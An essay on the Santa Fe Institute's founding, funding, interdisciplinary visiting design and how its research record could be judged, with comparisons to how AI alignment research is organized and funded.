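# The Santa Fe Institute and the Record of Interdisciplinary Research Institutes

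## What the Santa Fe Institute is and how its record can be judged

The Santa Fe Institute is a private, non-profit research centre in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Its members look for principles common to complex systems such as economies, ecologies and immune systems. A group of scientists from Los Alamos and Santa Fe, led by the chemist George Cowan, founded it in 1984. It grants no degrees, according to the entry *Santa Fe Institute* in the non-profit directory SHARE NM. Its money comes from philanthropic gifts and from federal and private grants, according to *About Complexity Explorer*, a page on the institute's online teaching site.

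The institute has about thirty researchers on site, and most of its affiliated researchers work elsewhere. The 2026 call for the Santa Fe Institute's *Complexity Postdoctoral Fellowship* lists 21 postdoctoral researchers, 10 resident faculty, more than 100 external faculty and an average of 1,000 visitors a year. Resident faculty have their main post at the institute, on fixed terms and without tenure. External faculty hold a title at the institute and visit it, but work at universities or laboratories elsewhere. Postdoctoral fellows stay for up to three years. Some visitors come in working groups, small teams from several institutions that meet for days at a time and continue the work at home.

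The Santa Fe Institute exists for interdisciplinary research, which combines the concepts, methods or data of two or more disciplines. It has no departments or laboratories. Most of its research is theoretical or computational, so a visitor needs little more than a desk, a computer and colleagues to debate with.

### Complexity in a market

Complexity science is the study of systems whose many interacting parts produce behaviour that is hard to predict from the parts alone. Stock markets are an example, and the institute's researchers built a well-known model of one.

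Suppose that every trader has a few rules of thumb for guessing tomorrow's price. One rule might be "if the price has risen for three days, it will rise again". Each trader acts on whichever rules have lately guessed best, drops the bad ones and now and then tries a new one. This is roughly how Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996), in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, set up the traders in their computer program. In a simplified version of their market, the price today is

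p(today) = [1 / (1 + r)] × the weighted average, over all traders, of (expected dividend + expected price tomorrow)

where r is the interest rate on a safe investment and the weights reflect how confident each forecast is. Take two equally confident traders and an interest rate of 5%. One expects a dividend of 5 and a price of 100, the other a dividend of 5 and a price of 110. The average of 105 and 115 is 110, and dividing by 1.05 gives a price today of about 104.8.

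The difficulty is the term for tomorrow's price, which depends on what everybody expects of the day after. To forecast it, a trader must forecast other people's forecasts, and their forecasts of his, without end. If all traders are identical and know it, each can calculate the correct price, but if they differ, they can only guess, watch what happens and adjust, however clever they are.

Suppose that many traders happen on the rising-price rule at about the same time. Their buying raises the price, which makes the rule look good, so they buy more. The result is a bubble, and later perhaps a crash, though nobody planned either. This is an example of emergence, the appearance in a whole system of patterns that no single part has.

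A market is also a complex adaptive system, meaning a complex system whose parts learn or evolve in response to one another. The computer scientist John Holland, who helped design the artificial market, did much to spread the term. Holland (1993) put economies, ecosystems, immune systems and the central nervous system in this class, and hoped that general principles would govern them all. *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) gives four features that they share: many agents act at once, they follow if-then rules, they reuse groups of rules as building blocks in new situations, and they change over time, mostly for the better. The traders in the artificial market fit this description well enough. Water in a pipe has many interacting parts and shows emergent behaviour, but it is not a complex adaptive system because its molecules don't learn.

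These concepts are not very firm, as the institute's own people acknowledge. According to the entry for *complexity* in the institute's online glossary, the word has no rigorous definition outside a specific context. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), writing from the institute, find no single accepted definition of emergence either, but they propose that any claim of emergence needs at least a shorter description of the system, in terms of large-scale quantities, that still predicts what the system will do. Engineers, for example, can calculate the flow of water from pressure and total mass without following individual molecules. Economists can make some progress with interest rates and unemployment, though less reliably. Holland thought that precise definitions could wait, since biologists have made rapid progress without a sharp definition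 of "life" or "species".

That defence is fair as far as it goes, but it implies that nobody can test "complexity" or show that a whole outlook has succeeded. An assessment of the institute should therefore count particular theorems, models and measurements, which can be tested.

### The likeness to AI alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims that their designers and users intend. The British government's AI Security Institute adds, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, that such systems should avoid harmful side effects and remain under human oversight and control. People who organize this research have good reason to look at Santa Fe, because they too need experts from many fields to work on a question that belongs to no single field.

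The AI Security Institute's own programme covers many fields. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and chose 60 projects in subjects including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT apply the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. A smaller fellowship recruited its first 20 fellows from fields including evolutionary biology and complex systems studies, according to the call for its second round, PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems*.

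*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, identifies the translation of ideas between fields as the main barrier to cooperation. Researchers also have no agreed method, or even an agreed aim. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three things that researchers mean by "alignment": that an AI system reliably does its task, that it does not worsen harmful trends in society, and that it does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. These aims can conflict. A researcher who worries about misinformation will want models that make fewer false statements, but one who worries about AI systems seizing control may object that this makes the models more capable without making them safer.

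Both fields also depend on donors. In *Complexity II* (1992), the physicist Philip Anderson, then vice chairman of the Santa Fe Institute's science board, put its yearly budget at $2–3 million, from at least four sources and private gifts. Its best-funded programme, in economics, grew out of the doubts that John Reed, the head of the bank Citicorp, had about conventional economic advice. In alignment, the AI Security Institute's programme has £27 million from governments, foundations and companies, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. PIBBSS has appealed for money on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects. The two fields now share some funders. In June 2026 OpenAI and Google DeepMind co-sponsored *AI and Multi-scale Human Intelligence*, a closed meeting at the Santa Fe Institute.

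A theorist can do good work on a short visit with a laptop, but much alignment research consists of experiments on large models. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) notes that most researchers cannot get the computing power that rigorous work of this kind requires. A visiting programme that suits theorists may therefore do little for researchers who run these experiments.

### Three tests for a durable result

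A result here means a finding, a theorem or a method. It should pass three tests to count as a durable result in the institute's favour.

*Outsiders still use it.* About ten years after publication, people with no tie to the institute should be relying on the result in their own work. Ten years is somewhat arbitrary, but it is long enough for a fashion to pass. It also rules out anything published after 2016, which excludes nearly all alignment research, since Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" only to about that year. Alignment research has the further difficulty that a method may work on today's models and fail on their successors.

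*It has survived independent tests.* Someone outside the original team has checked the result with a test it could have failed. Use alone is weak evidence, because people can rely on a mistaken idea for decades.

When traders in the institute's artificial stock market tried out new rules slowly, the market settled into the calm state that standard theory predicts, with little trading. When they tried new rules faster, trading grew heavy and bubbles and crashes appeared. Arthur and colleagues called the faster rate more realistic, but *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014), an outside review, says new strategies appear in the model too fast to be realistic. The disagreement matters because this rate determines which kind of market the model produces. In a 2021 essay discussed in the Conversable Economist blog post *What is complexity economics* (2021), Arthur granted that prices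 in the model differ from the standard prediction by only 2% or 3%. He replied that traders in real markets make their money from small departures.

*It can be attributed to the institute.* This criterion concerns how far a result exists because of the institute and not because of its authors' other employers. All five designers of the artificial market gave the Santa Fe Institute as an affiliation in 1996. Four of them also had posts elsewhere, at Michigan, Wisconsin, Duke and Brunel. The fifth, W. Brian Arthur, held the institute's Citibank professorship. Without the institute, a computer scientist from Michigan and a physicist from Duke would plausibly not have written a paper on asset prices together, but that is a guess, and the listed affiliations are not enough to confirm it.

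Holland's own theory includes a version of this difficulty, which he called the credit assignment problem. A chess player who wins learns almost nothing about which early moves made the win possible. Holland thought research had the same problem, and that funders should find ways to reward the early, costly work that makes later success possible. A week of conversation at Santa Fe might be work of this kind or might change nothing, and the finished paper may not show which. He also advised funders to accept high failure rates, because a few great successes make up for many failures. If he was right, an institute's average paper is a poor guide to its worth, and evaluators should look for a handful of exceptional results.

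### The selection effect

Comparing scientists who went to an institute with scientists who did not raises a statistical problem of attribution. The groups may differ because of a selection effect, meaning that the institute chose better people or projects rather than improving them.

Some invented numbers make it plain. An institute invites 100 scientists. Over the next ten years they write, on average, four influential papers each. Another 100 scientists of the same age and in the same fields, whom nobody invited, write two each. The invited group has done twice as well, and a fundraiser would be tempted to print that on a brochure. But the comparison that matters is with what the invited scientists would have written if they had stayed at home, which nobody can observe. The gap of two papers has a different meaning for each answer:

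| Papers each invited scientist would have written anyway | Part of the gap due to selection | Part due to the institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | −1 |

In the third row, the invited scientists would have written twice as many influential papers as the others even without visiting, so the doubled count is not evidence of the institute's effect. In the last row, each of them wrote one fewer paper because of the visits, perhaps due to the time and travel, and the brochure would look the same.

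The Santa Fe Institute surely selects its scientists, and they also select themselves. It asks fellowship applicants for "an exemplary academic record" and three letters of recommendation. Anderson recalled that the more eminent and successful scientists were, the more eager they were to join, and that a first-rate person rarely turned the institute down. He meant this as praise, and he was hardly a neutral witness, but his account is a reason to give the institute less credit for its members' work, since a place full of people who were already eminent will have an impressive list of publications whatever happens there.

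People who study research funding know the problem well. The blog Nintil raises it about two American awards for outstanding scientists, whose winners go on to write highly cited papers but already had to be successful to win. *Does peer review choose the best science?*, a study of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health, gives a clearer example. If applicants from elite universities write more highly cited papers in any case, a panel could appear to judge science well just by ranking the universities, without reading any applications.

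Two methods partly correct for differences in quality between the researchers who are selected and those who are not. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) compares researchers who won grants from New Zealand's Marsden Fund with applicants who did not, using the reviewers' evaluations of each proposal to adjust for quality. Other studies compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, on the assumption that chance decided between them. Both methods need a list of scored applicants, which does not exist where visitors come by informal invitation.

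### What each kind of evidence can show

Founding documents are good evidence of what people intended and what they promised donors, but they cannot show that the plan worked. Interviews and observation can show how a visit unfolds and why a collaboration starts or stalls, which paper counts cannot. However, the people who agree to be interviewed tend to be those who came back, and they remember the good conversations.

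Tests of particular claims are the best evidence of whether a result is true. Several of the institute's best-known claims concern power laws, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, as the area of a square varies with the second power of its side. Other scientists can test these claims against new data, but a successful test does not show whether the institute deserves credit for the idea. Evidence that outsiders use a result does not show this either.

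Citation counts measure attention. They cover thousands of papers at once, and they are useful for judging synthesis centres, which are publicly funded and host visiting working groups to combine existing data and theory. But a citation can be a criticism or a courtesy, and the selection effect can distort any raw comparison of counts.

Experiments can avoid selection effects by randomly choosing which scientists meet. Those who meet and those who don't should then be alike on average, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the meeting. Experiments answer narrower questions, though, because it is far easier to randomly assign people to a short encounter than to a three-year fellowship. Histories of similar institutes cover longer periods and can show what happens when a founder leaves or a donor loses interest. But there are few such histories, and an institute can close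 for reasons unrelated to the quality of its science.

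## Founding documents: the institute that was planned and the one that was built

The founders of the Santa Fe Institute planned a graduate university with its own laboratories and an endowment of well over $200 million, but their entire budget in 1985 was $83,000. The institute had a small staff, a stream of visitors and a reliance on computers at least partly because the money for the original plan never arrived. Later institutes copied these features.

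### George Cowan's group at Los Alamos

George Cowan, the chemist who led the founders, had worked on the atomic bomb and later held a senior post at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory near Santa Fe. German's *Conception to birth*, the institute's own two-part history, traces the idea for the institute to a 1956 summer gathering at the Aspen Institute in Colorado. Cowan, the only scientist in a discussion of literature, gave a talk on what entropy, the tendency of physical systems towards disorder, might explain about human society. The others preferred Plato and did not like the talk. Cowan enjoyed the mixture of people but thought the discussion should have started from facts.

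In the early 1980s he sat on the White House Science Council, which advised President Reagan's staff, and came away thinking that the staff cared much more about politics than about science. He also blamed his fellow scientists. He thought physicists had made a virtue of avoiding "soft" subjects, and that natural scientists would therefore have to make the first move.

From 1982 he gathered senior colleagues at Los Alamos every week to discuss large problems in science and a possible new institute to work on them. Everybody had a different institute in mind, but they roughly agreed on a school that would grant PhDs, with eminent professors, visiting collaborators, a leading role for postdoctoral researchers and no departments. David Pines, a physicist at the University of Illinois, joined in early 1983. He soon brought in Murray Gell-Mann of Caltech, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work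 on subatomic particles.

Pines told German that the founders thought universities were badly equipped to nurture new fields, though they were not disillusioned with academic life. One problem was funding. Helene Slansky, who helped organize the first meetings, recalled Gell-Mann explaining that a physicist and a biologist who wanted to work together had to ask for money either as physicists or as biologists.

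Anderson claimed more broadly that most scientific revolutions begin outside or between established fields. He named radio astronomy and molecular biology, and said such subjects had emerged in flexible places like Bell Laboratories, the Rockefeller Institute and the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. These examples support the case for the institute the founders planned more than the case for the one they got, since all three places had laboratories, permanent staff and fairly dependable money.

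### Gell-Mann's "great synthesis" and the 1984 workshops

The intellectual ambition came mostly from Gell-Mann. In *The Concept of the Institute*, the published version of his founding talk, he granted that science was specializing but argued that it was also converging. Parts of different disciplines, rather than whole disciplines, were joining to form new subjects, as when part of computer science meets part of immunology.

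In a 1997 Web of Stories interview, *Research and study at Santa Fe. The founding workshops*, Gell-Mann said he thought the institute should try to find a great synthesis, a theory that connects a wide range of separate facts, on the scale of evolution or plate tectonics. Plate tectonics, for example, explains earthquakes, volcanoes and the positions of the continents by the movement of the earth's outer shell. He did not know what the new synthesis would concern and did not regard success as certain. Forty years after the institute's founding, its own researchers have no agreed definition of complexity, so it has not met this standard, which very few research organizations have ever met.

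The founders needed an audience, and the Los Alamos physicist Herbert Anderson suggested inviting the best scientists they could find and asking what interested them. Expecting many refusals, they sent out a lot of invitations, but about 90% of the scientists accepted, so they had to hold two workshops instead of one, for some 60 people in all. The School of American Research in Santa Fe lent its boardroom, and the MacArthur and Carnegie foundations gave $50,000.

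Participants gave different dates for the workshops. Gell-Mann, in the 1997 interview, put them in November and December, and German put the first in late October. Pines (1988), in *Original Foreword to the 1988 edition of Emerging Syntheses in Science*, gave 5–6 October and 10–11 November 1984, but about thirty years later, in *An Institution without Fiefdoms*, gave 6–7 October for the first. The 1988 dates are the most credible because Pines wrote them down soonest after the event, in the published proceedings. They also fit German's account, in which Cowan closed the second workshop on 11 November. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who took part and kept his notes, also gives 5–6 October.

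Wolfram, who later created the software Mathematica, was 25 at the time. In *My Part in an Origin Story*, he remembers about two dozen men, mostly in their sixties, discussing how to organize a great new university. Eventually he asked what they would do if they raised only a few million dollars instead of two billion. Cowan asked what he would suggest, and Wolfram proposed that the institute concentrate on a general theory of complex systems.

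Wolfram credits that speech with getting people to talk about complexity as a subject in itself. Gell-Mann's explanation was that most of the talks, to the organizers' surprise, concerned simplicity and complexity, and that many also concerned evolution, learning and adaptation. Both explanations can be true, but the invitation Wolfram received in July already described the subject as "highly complex, interactive systems", so the theme predated his speech. With his question about money, Wolfram anticipated the institute's development better than the founders had in anything they wrote down.

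### The plan and the outcome

The founders gave different figures for how much money the institute needed. A 1984 vision statement called for an endowment of about $250 million, and according to German, Gell-Mann spoke of "3 units", meaning $300 million. In *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, the sociologist of science Li Vigni (2025) reports a target of $230 million from the institute's archives. He found that the founders planned to spend it as follows: $80 million on forty professorial chairs, $60 million on hiring a hundred scientists, $20 million on laboratories, offices and seminar rooms, and $70 million on other running needs.

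An endowment is invested capital, and its owner normally spends only a small part each year. At 5%, a common rate, $250 million would have produced

0.05 × $250 million = $12.5 million a year.

The institute's budget was $83,000 in 1985, less than 1% of the income its founders had hoped for, and only $97,000 in 1986. Most gifts were between $1,000 and $5,000, and many came from the institute's own board members. By 2019 and 2020 the budget was about $12 million, close to the founders' goal. But a dollar was then worth less than half what it had been in 1984, and the institute had to keep raising the money from donors and funding agencies.

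The following comparison uses the plans that German and Li Vigni describe, and their and Anderson's accounts of what existed by the early 1990s.

| | Planned in 1984 | In place by the early 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Endowment of $230–300 million | Yearly budget of $2–3 million from grants and gifts |
| Staff | Forty chairs and a hundred scientists | A few postdocs and visiting external faculty |
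| Teaching | A school that grants PhDs | Short summer and winter schools |
| Research | Formal networks, each on one emerging question | Programmes built on personal contacts |
| Site | A campus with laboratories and room for neighbouring organizations | A former convent, then temporary premises |

The founders gave up the PhD school slowly. Pines recalled that they did not formally drop it until after Edward Knapp became president in 1991, when they plainly had no hope of paying for it. At the board's first meeting, in March 1985, the mathematician Isadore Singer was uneasy about how many members came from Los Alamos. The mathematical biologist Jack Cowan (not George Cowan) asked for more people from the liberal arts and humanities.

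The research networks failed in a less obvious way. Pines's 1988 foreword lists them among the institute's first priorities. They were meant to keep researchers in an emerging field in contact through workshops, exchanges of students and postdocs, and computer links. The institute brought together small groups on theoretical immunology, protein structure, artificial intelligence, cognition and patterns that repeat at different scales. In September 1987 John Holland and the biologist Marcus Feldman ran a workshop on computational approaches to evolution, which the leadership hoped would start a major network.

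None of the formal networks fully took hold. "We had our own personal networks, period," Pines told German. Yet in 1992 Anderson wrote that the real core of each programme was usually a network of like-minded people around the country, and immunology was still one of the continuing programmes. The informal contacts seem to have survived without the formal structure, plausibly because the founders had recruited people they knew or admired, who didn't need a committee to keep in touch.

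The early meetings left little trace in the scientific literature. Gell-Mann and the Los Alamos physicist Richard Slansky led one in 1985 on superstring theory, which describes elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings. Pines thought the subject too narrow for the institute, but the meeting led to the institute's first acknowledgment in a scientific journal. In a note, the physicist Pierre Ramond thanked two colleagues for conversations there and the organizers for the stimulating atmosphere. The acknowledgment does not show how much the conversations mattered.

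### How the first real money came and what it bought

In 1986 Cowan hired a fundraiser, Ron Zee, with enough money to pay him for a few months. The large grants came within about a year, and each began with a personal connection.

The first grant was from the US Department of Energy. Cowan knew Alvin Trivelpiece, its head of research, through the White House Science Council, and Trivelpiece arranged $250,000 a year for four years. The National Science Foundation, the main American agency for basic research, was harder to persuade. Its director, Erich Bloch, visited Santa Fe in 1986 and promised nothing during the day. At dinner at the Pineses' house, Jack Campbell, a former governor of New Mexico, asked him what good the foundation was. Campbell said its experts reviewed proposals from experts in their own fields, and asked how it could ever support anything new. Bloch then matched the Energy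 Department's $250,000 a year for several years.

Pines's account of the evening leaves out that Knapp, vice chairman of the institute's board, had been head of the National Science Foundation.

Citicorp's money had a similar history. John Reed began to doubt economic advice after the bank took heavy losses in Latin America that its economists had not foreseen. In 1986 he met Robert McCormick Adams, the archaeologist who ran the Smithsonian Institution and had attended the founding workshops. German says they met by chance, but Anderson says the economist Carl Kaysen, who had also attended the workshops, sponsored the conversation. Reed came to Santa Fe that August for a day's discussion of international finance and agreed to pay for a longer meeting.

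That meeting took place in 1987. Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, brought ten leading economists together with ten of the institute's scientists for two weeks of talks and argument. Afterwards Reed committed $1 million over four years to a programme in economics. W. Brian Arthur of Stanford led it and became the institute's first resident fellow.

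The three grants came to about $750,000 a year, nearly eight times the whole budget of 1986. They paid for workshops and visits to Santa Fe. In 1987 the institute moved from a small office above a bank to the Cristo Rey Convent, which it rented very cheaply. Under the original plan, each professorial chair would have required a $2 million endowment, so all of Citicorp's money would have paid for half a chair. Instead, it funded four years of visits and meetings and started the institute's best-known programme.

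A new institute could copy this way of spending money more easily than the way Cowan's group raised it. The group included a former head of the National Science Foundation, a White House adviser, the head of the Smithsonian and several Nobel laureates. Gell-Mann was also a director of the MacArthur Foundation, according to a biographical note on the website Edge, which gives no years. The grants are stronger evidence that officials and a banker trusted these people than that anyone outside the group found the plan convincing.

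### Why there are no laboratories

Complexity institutes around the world own computers and almost no other scientific equipment. Li Vigni thinks historians have explained this too easily, by saying that complex systems require computers or that cheap computers happened to arrive in the 1980s. Other disciplines study cities, ecosystems and epidemics with surveys, fieldwork and experiments, so Li Vigni thinks the subject doesn't force researchers to work only with simulations.

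The archives show that the founders wanted the institute to do experiments as well as theory. Its articles of incorporation of 22 May 1984, when it was called the Rio Grande Institute, gave it the power to run laboratories. (A treatment centre for alcoholics held the name "Santa Fe Institute", which Cowan later bought for $5,000.) Gell-Mann told the October workshop that theory would be especially important at first, but that the institute would also do experiments and observation. He ruled out only the very expensive kinds, such as particle physics and oceanography. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, one of the early fellows, remembered looking at a site west of the town where laboratories might have been possible.

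The first obstacle was money, and the second, in Li Vigni's account, was the purchase of a house. In 1993 the institute wanted to buy the Hurley residence, a mansion in the hills above Santa Fe, and some of the neighbours objected in letters to the newspapers. They feared traffic, the loss of open land and a worse owner if the institute ever went bankrupt, and some suspected that the institute was a government think tank. The city approved the purchase on conditions that included a ban on student dormitories and laboratories. The institute promised not to allow laboratory work with chemicals, biological facilities or radioactive or other hazardous materials.

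The archival evidence is much stronger for lack of money than for the neighbours' opposition as the reason the institute had no laboratories. The neighbours' main complaints were not about laboratories, and the institute still had none after nine years. Its vice president, Bruce Abell, told the city board that there were no laboratories "nor any contemplated". Abell was trying to win a vote, so he may have exaggerated, but Daniel Stein, a physicist and early postdoctoral fellow, recalled that experiments would have cost far more than the founders could raise. Stein thought the purchase of the house ended a debate that lack of money had already nearly decided.

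The institute's promise, as worded, would also have allowed a room for experiments on how people make decisions, since such a room needs no chemicals. Li Vigni finds that institutes of this type hardly ever have equipment for behavioural research either, and very few of them can have had neighbours like these.

The founders' own habits probably mattered a great deal, as Li Vigni accepts. Most of them were physicists, and several had used computers in nuclear research. Darragh Nagle, who attended the first meetings, recalled that people were thinking about supercomputers from the start. The founders wanted laboratories, but they wanted professors more, and even in the $230 million plan, laboratories, offices and seminar rooms together received less than a tenth of the money.

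Working without laboratories had a scientific drawback. The British biologist John Maynard Smith, who visited twice, complained in a 1995 *Scientific American* article that the institute's research on artificial life, computer programs that imitate living things, was "basically a fact-free science". Ellen Goldberg, a microbiologist who became president in 1996, pushed for more work with experimenters elsewhere. In that year's call for postdoctoral fellows, the institute promised special consideration to applicants whose projects included experiments or data collection at other institutions.

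The advantage was that the institute became cheap to run and easy to imitate. In 2013 it replaced its computing cluster for $50,000, and in 2019 and 2020 it spent only about 2% of its budget on technology.

### Did the institute carry a market view of society?

Two scholars have made a political argument about the institute. One is Li Vigni, whose *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute* (2022) argues that the idea of the complex adaptive system promotes a Darwinian and capitalist view of the economy. The title refers to Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist who held that markets make use of scattered knowledge that no central planner could collect. The worry is roughly that if a model treats an economy like an ecosystem, as a population of agents who compete and adapt, readers may take competition for a fact of nature, when it depends on laws and customs that people could change. Li Vigni adds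 that the institute was itself set up like a nimble firm among competitors, and that its style of fundraising tended to turn science into a commodity.

In *The ultimate think tank*, Baker (2022) writes that during the 1990s and 2000s the institute depended more and more on donations from corporations and from libertarian business leaders, who favour free markets and very limited government. Baker explains this by arguing that donors can value the social world around a science as much as its ideas.

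The founding papers give little support to the idea that the institute began with a view about markets. Cowan said he was worried about the gap between scientists and humanists, a theme he took from the novelist and chemist C. P. Snow. Pines's *Emerging Syntheses in Science*, the workshop proceedings, has chapters on archaeology, linguistics, visual hallucinations and war, but none on economics. Economics arrived two years later with funding from Citicorp, when the two government grants were bringing in twice as much each year as the bank. The papers give more support to the Darwinian part of the charge, since several of the 1984 speakers explained human behaviour by evolution before any banker was involved.

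Li Vigni's own later research raises a second difficulty. The 2022 article describes an institute conceived as an agile organization, but the documents in the 2025 article describe plans for forty endowed chairs and a large campus. The founders did want some flexibility, since they rejected departments from the beginning, but the institute's lean form looks mostly like the result of failed fundraising.

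The form also had precedents in science. Anderson compared the institute's programmes to those at Woods Hole, the marine research centre in Massachusetts, and at the theoretical physics institutes in Trieste and Santa Barbara, which ran largely on public money. Li Vigni's *Complexity sciences* (2021) had already offered an explanation of the field's looseness without appealing to market ideology. It describes the field as a "scientific platform", a meeting point where specialists with a flexible common ground pursue aims that may be parallel rather than shared.

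The research itself is mixed evidence for a libertarian agenda. The institute's artificial stock market produced bubbles and crashes, which hardly recommends free markets, though Li Vigni could reply that a model can show markets crashing and still treat them as natural. In 2017 the economists Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi published a paper on Hayek. A Santa Fe Institute news release about it quotes the view that one can value Hayek's insights into markets without accepting laissez-faire politics. The institute later took $6.5 million from the Omidyar Network to study, among other things, the inequalities of the modern economy. This is evidence against a libertarian research agenda but not against dependence on business fortunes, because the Omidyar money came from the founder of eBay.

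The statistician Cosma Shalizi complains in the online notebook *Hayek, F. A. von (1899–1992)* that Li Vigni misread one of his old pieces, but admits that he has not yet given the 2022 article a fair reading.

None of this weakens Baker's claim, which concerns a later period. If anything, the failure of the original plan makes it more believable. The founders sought private money because they wanted independence, and a large endowment might have given it to them. Without one, the institute had to go on pleasing donors. The founding papers also contain better evidence for a different bias, towards physics. Cowan hoped that the spread of the hard sciences into the soft ones might become the most important achievement of the twenty-first century. In 1993, after a joint workshop, the archaeologist George Gumerman wrote to Gell-Mann, worried that the organizers assumed archaeologists could only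 learn from the institute's experts, not teach them. To its credit, the institute printed the letter in its bulletin.

### Insiders wrote most of the history

The institute published German's account, and German's main witness was Pines, the institute's first vice president, who had also chaired its board and edited the proceedings. Where German and the proceedings agree, Pines may be the source of both. Of the first-hand witnesses, Wolfram is the closest to an outsider, since he founded his own centre instead of joining. But he wrote his recollections for the institute's new edition of the proceedings, and he has a claim to priority to defend. Geoffrey West, the physicist who listened to Gell-Mann's reminiscences in 1997, was also a member of the institute.

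The papers from 1984 are more reliable than memories, but the institute itself keeps the archives, and Pines describes its published transcript of the founding discussions as slightly edited. Cowan's first large fundraising letter, printed with the transcript, was meant to impress donors, so it is not reliable evidence of what he privately expected.

About one in ten of the scientists invited in 1984 declined, and the large foundations mostly took little notice of the institute in its first years. Their own accounts of why are missing, and might have been instructive. German's history contains only Pines's guess that the institute "probably looked a little chancy".

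## Interviews and observation: how the visiting design works and where it strains

Several outsiders have interviewed the Santa Fe Institute's scientists or watched them at work. Their accounts explain how short visits lead to papers and where the arrangement breaks down.

### From an invitation to a joint paper

The Network for Ecological Theory Integration is a collaboration that grew up around the institute. Its members are ecologists, mathematicians and physicists in the United States, Europe, Australia and Chile who think ecology needs general mathematical theories as well as models of particular places. Most of them are also members of the institute, according to Li Vigni's *Complexity sciences*.

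Such a collaboration begins when an organizer chooses whom to invite to a meeting. In August 2025, Yuanzhao Zhang, a postdoctoral fellow, and Karen Willcox, an external faculty member from the University of Texas at Austin, invited a small group of mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists to Santa Fe for two days. According to *Parallax* (2025), the Santa Fe Institute's quarterly newsletter, they discussed digital twins, which are computer models of physical objects that change with live data from the originals. A young researcher can evidently start a working group, at least with a senior partner. The drawback is that organizers tend to think first of people they already know.

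The ecologists met at longer gatherings called integrative workshops, which the institute invented. Two or three dozen people meet for one or two weeks, and everybody gives a talk. The participants then propose connections between the talks. For instance, an ecologist's records of which species eat which might fit a physicist's equations for flows through a network.

Then everyone goes home. Dillon (2001), in *Review of the Santa Fe Institute*, found that the institute called itself an "institute without walls", which meant that visitors carried on the research from their own universities by email, fax and phone. They also came back. Those who return often enough may get a title, as three scientists whom Dillon profiled did by different routes:

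- James Crutchfield, a physicist at Berkeley, first visited in the late 1980s and soon joined the external faculty. He divided his time between the two places for several years before moving to Santa Fe full time.
- Mark Newman, also a physicist, came to a conference in 1994 because he liked Stuart Kauffman's research on evolution. He returned as a postdoctoral fellow in 1996 and stayed on as a research professor.
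- Ricard Solé, who trained in both physics and biology, joined the external faculty in 1997 and kept his research group in Barcelona.

Newman and Solé published a joint article on extinctions in the fossil record in 2001. More recent appointments follow Solé's pattern. All seven people who joined the external faculty in 2024 were already professors, including a chemist at Glasgow and a music professor at Princeton, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *SFI welcomes new External Faculty 2024* (2024).

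The ecologists' workshops led to *On Theory in Ecology*, which Marquet and colleagues published in 2014 in *BioScience*, an ordinary biology journal. They argued that a theory should have clear postulates, few assumptions and predictions that follow logically from them. Li Vigni traces this ideal to physics.

The visitors' universities keep paying them while they are away, and the institute finds the money for the meeting. In 2024 the Sloan Foundation gave it $45,200 for a workshop on how research disciplines are dealing with AI. If thirty people came, that would be about $1,500 each, which is enough only because the grant doesn't have to cover salaries. Longer meetings are harder to arrange. The longest working group in the institute's history lasted four weeks and took place in August, when few professors teach. The Zegar Family Foundation and the Omidyar Network paid for it, and economists,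 central bankers and physicists worked on computer models of economies.

Researchers who write a joint paper get the credit for it, and they mostly claim it for their home fields. Li Vigni found that his interviewees listed complexity second, third or fourth in their CVs, if they mentioned it at all. A French geographer called the label a totem for gathering people who work on very different topics. The institute can also count the same paper as the work of its external faculty. Both claims are fair. The ecologists would presumably have studied ecosystems even if they had never seen Santa Fe, but the institute plausibly added regular contact among people on four continents.

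### What twelve insiders told Harvard in 2001

Dillon wrote his review for Project Zero, a Harvard research group that studies learning. The group wanted to know what makes good interdisciplinary work possible. In the spring of 2001 he and a colleague, Kaley Middlebrooks, spent a week in Santa Fe. They interviewed seven researchers and five administrators for an hour and a half each and joined the afternoon teas.

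Dillon reported four qualities of successful members: a reputation for rigorous science, openness to other fields and excitement about them, the ability to ask good questions without much guidance, and the ability to teach. He took the list from Ginger Richardson, the associate vice president, who was explaining what the institute looked for in candidates, and other people gave him similar answers. The list therefore describes a hiring policy. To find out whether these qualities lead to success, Dillon would have needed some members who lacked them, but the institute generally did not invite back people who preferred to work alone. He also admitted that he had very little data on teaching.

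The choice of institutions has the same weakness. Project Zero set out to study outstanding places and considered only those that had existed for at least five years and had clear goals, a steady direction and some success. An institute with the same design that collapsed after four years could not have qualified. Dillon's conclusion that Santa Fe was "tremendously successful" is partly a result of how his team chose institutions.

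The interviews are much more informative about how collaborations work. Newman said that when he enters a new field, he first reads a lot about one narrow part of it. For his work on social networks, he read the main sociological texts, then used what he had learned to attract a sociologist who was willing to work with a physicist. Newman supplied the mathematics, while the sociologist knew which problems others had already solved and which ideas led nowhere.

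Crutchfield had a harder time with biologists. He likes to strip a system down to its simplest parts and see how much they explain. If that shows a mechanism isn't essential to evolution, he said, a biologist who has studied it for twenty-five years will be unhappy. Biologists also do far more experiments than theory, and many are uneasy with mathematics, so he could lose a promising partner by writing equations on the board. He learned to explain only what mattered for the partner's experiments. Above all, he stopped trying to convert people and looked for biologists who already liked theory. He was wary of smooth talkers, who often had little to offer when the hard thinking began.

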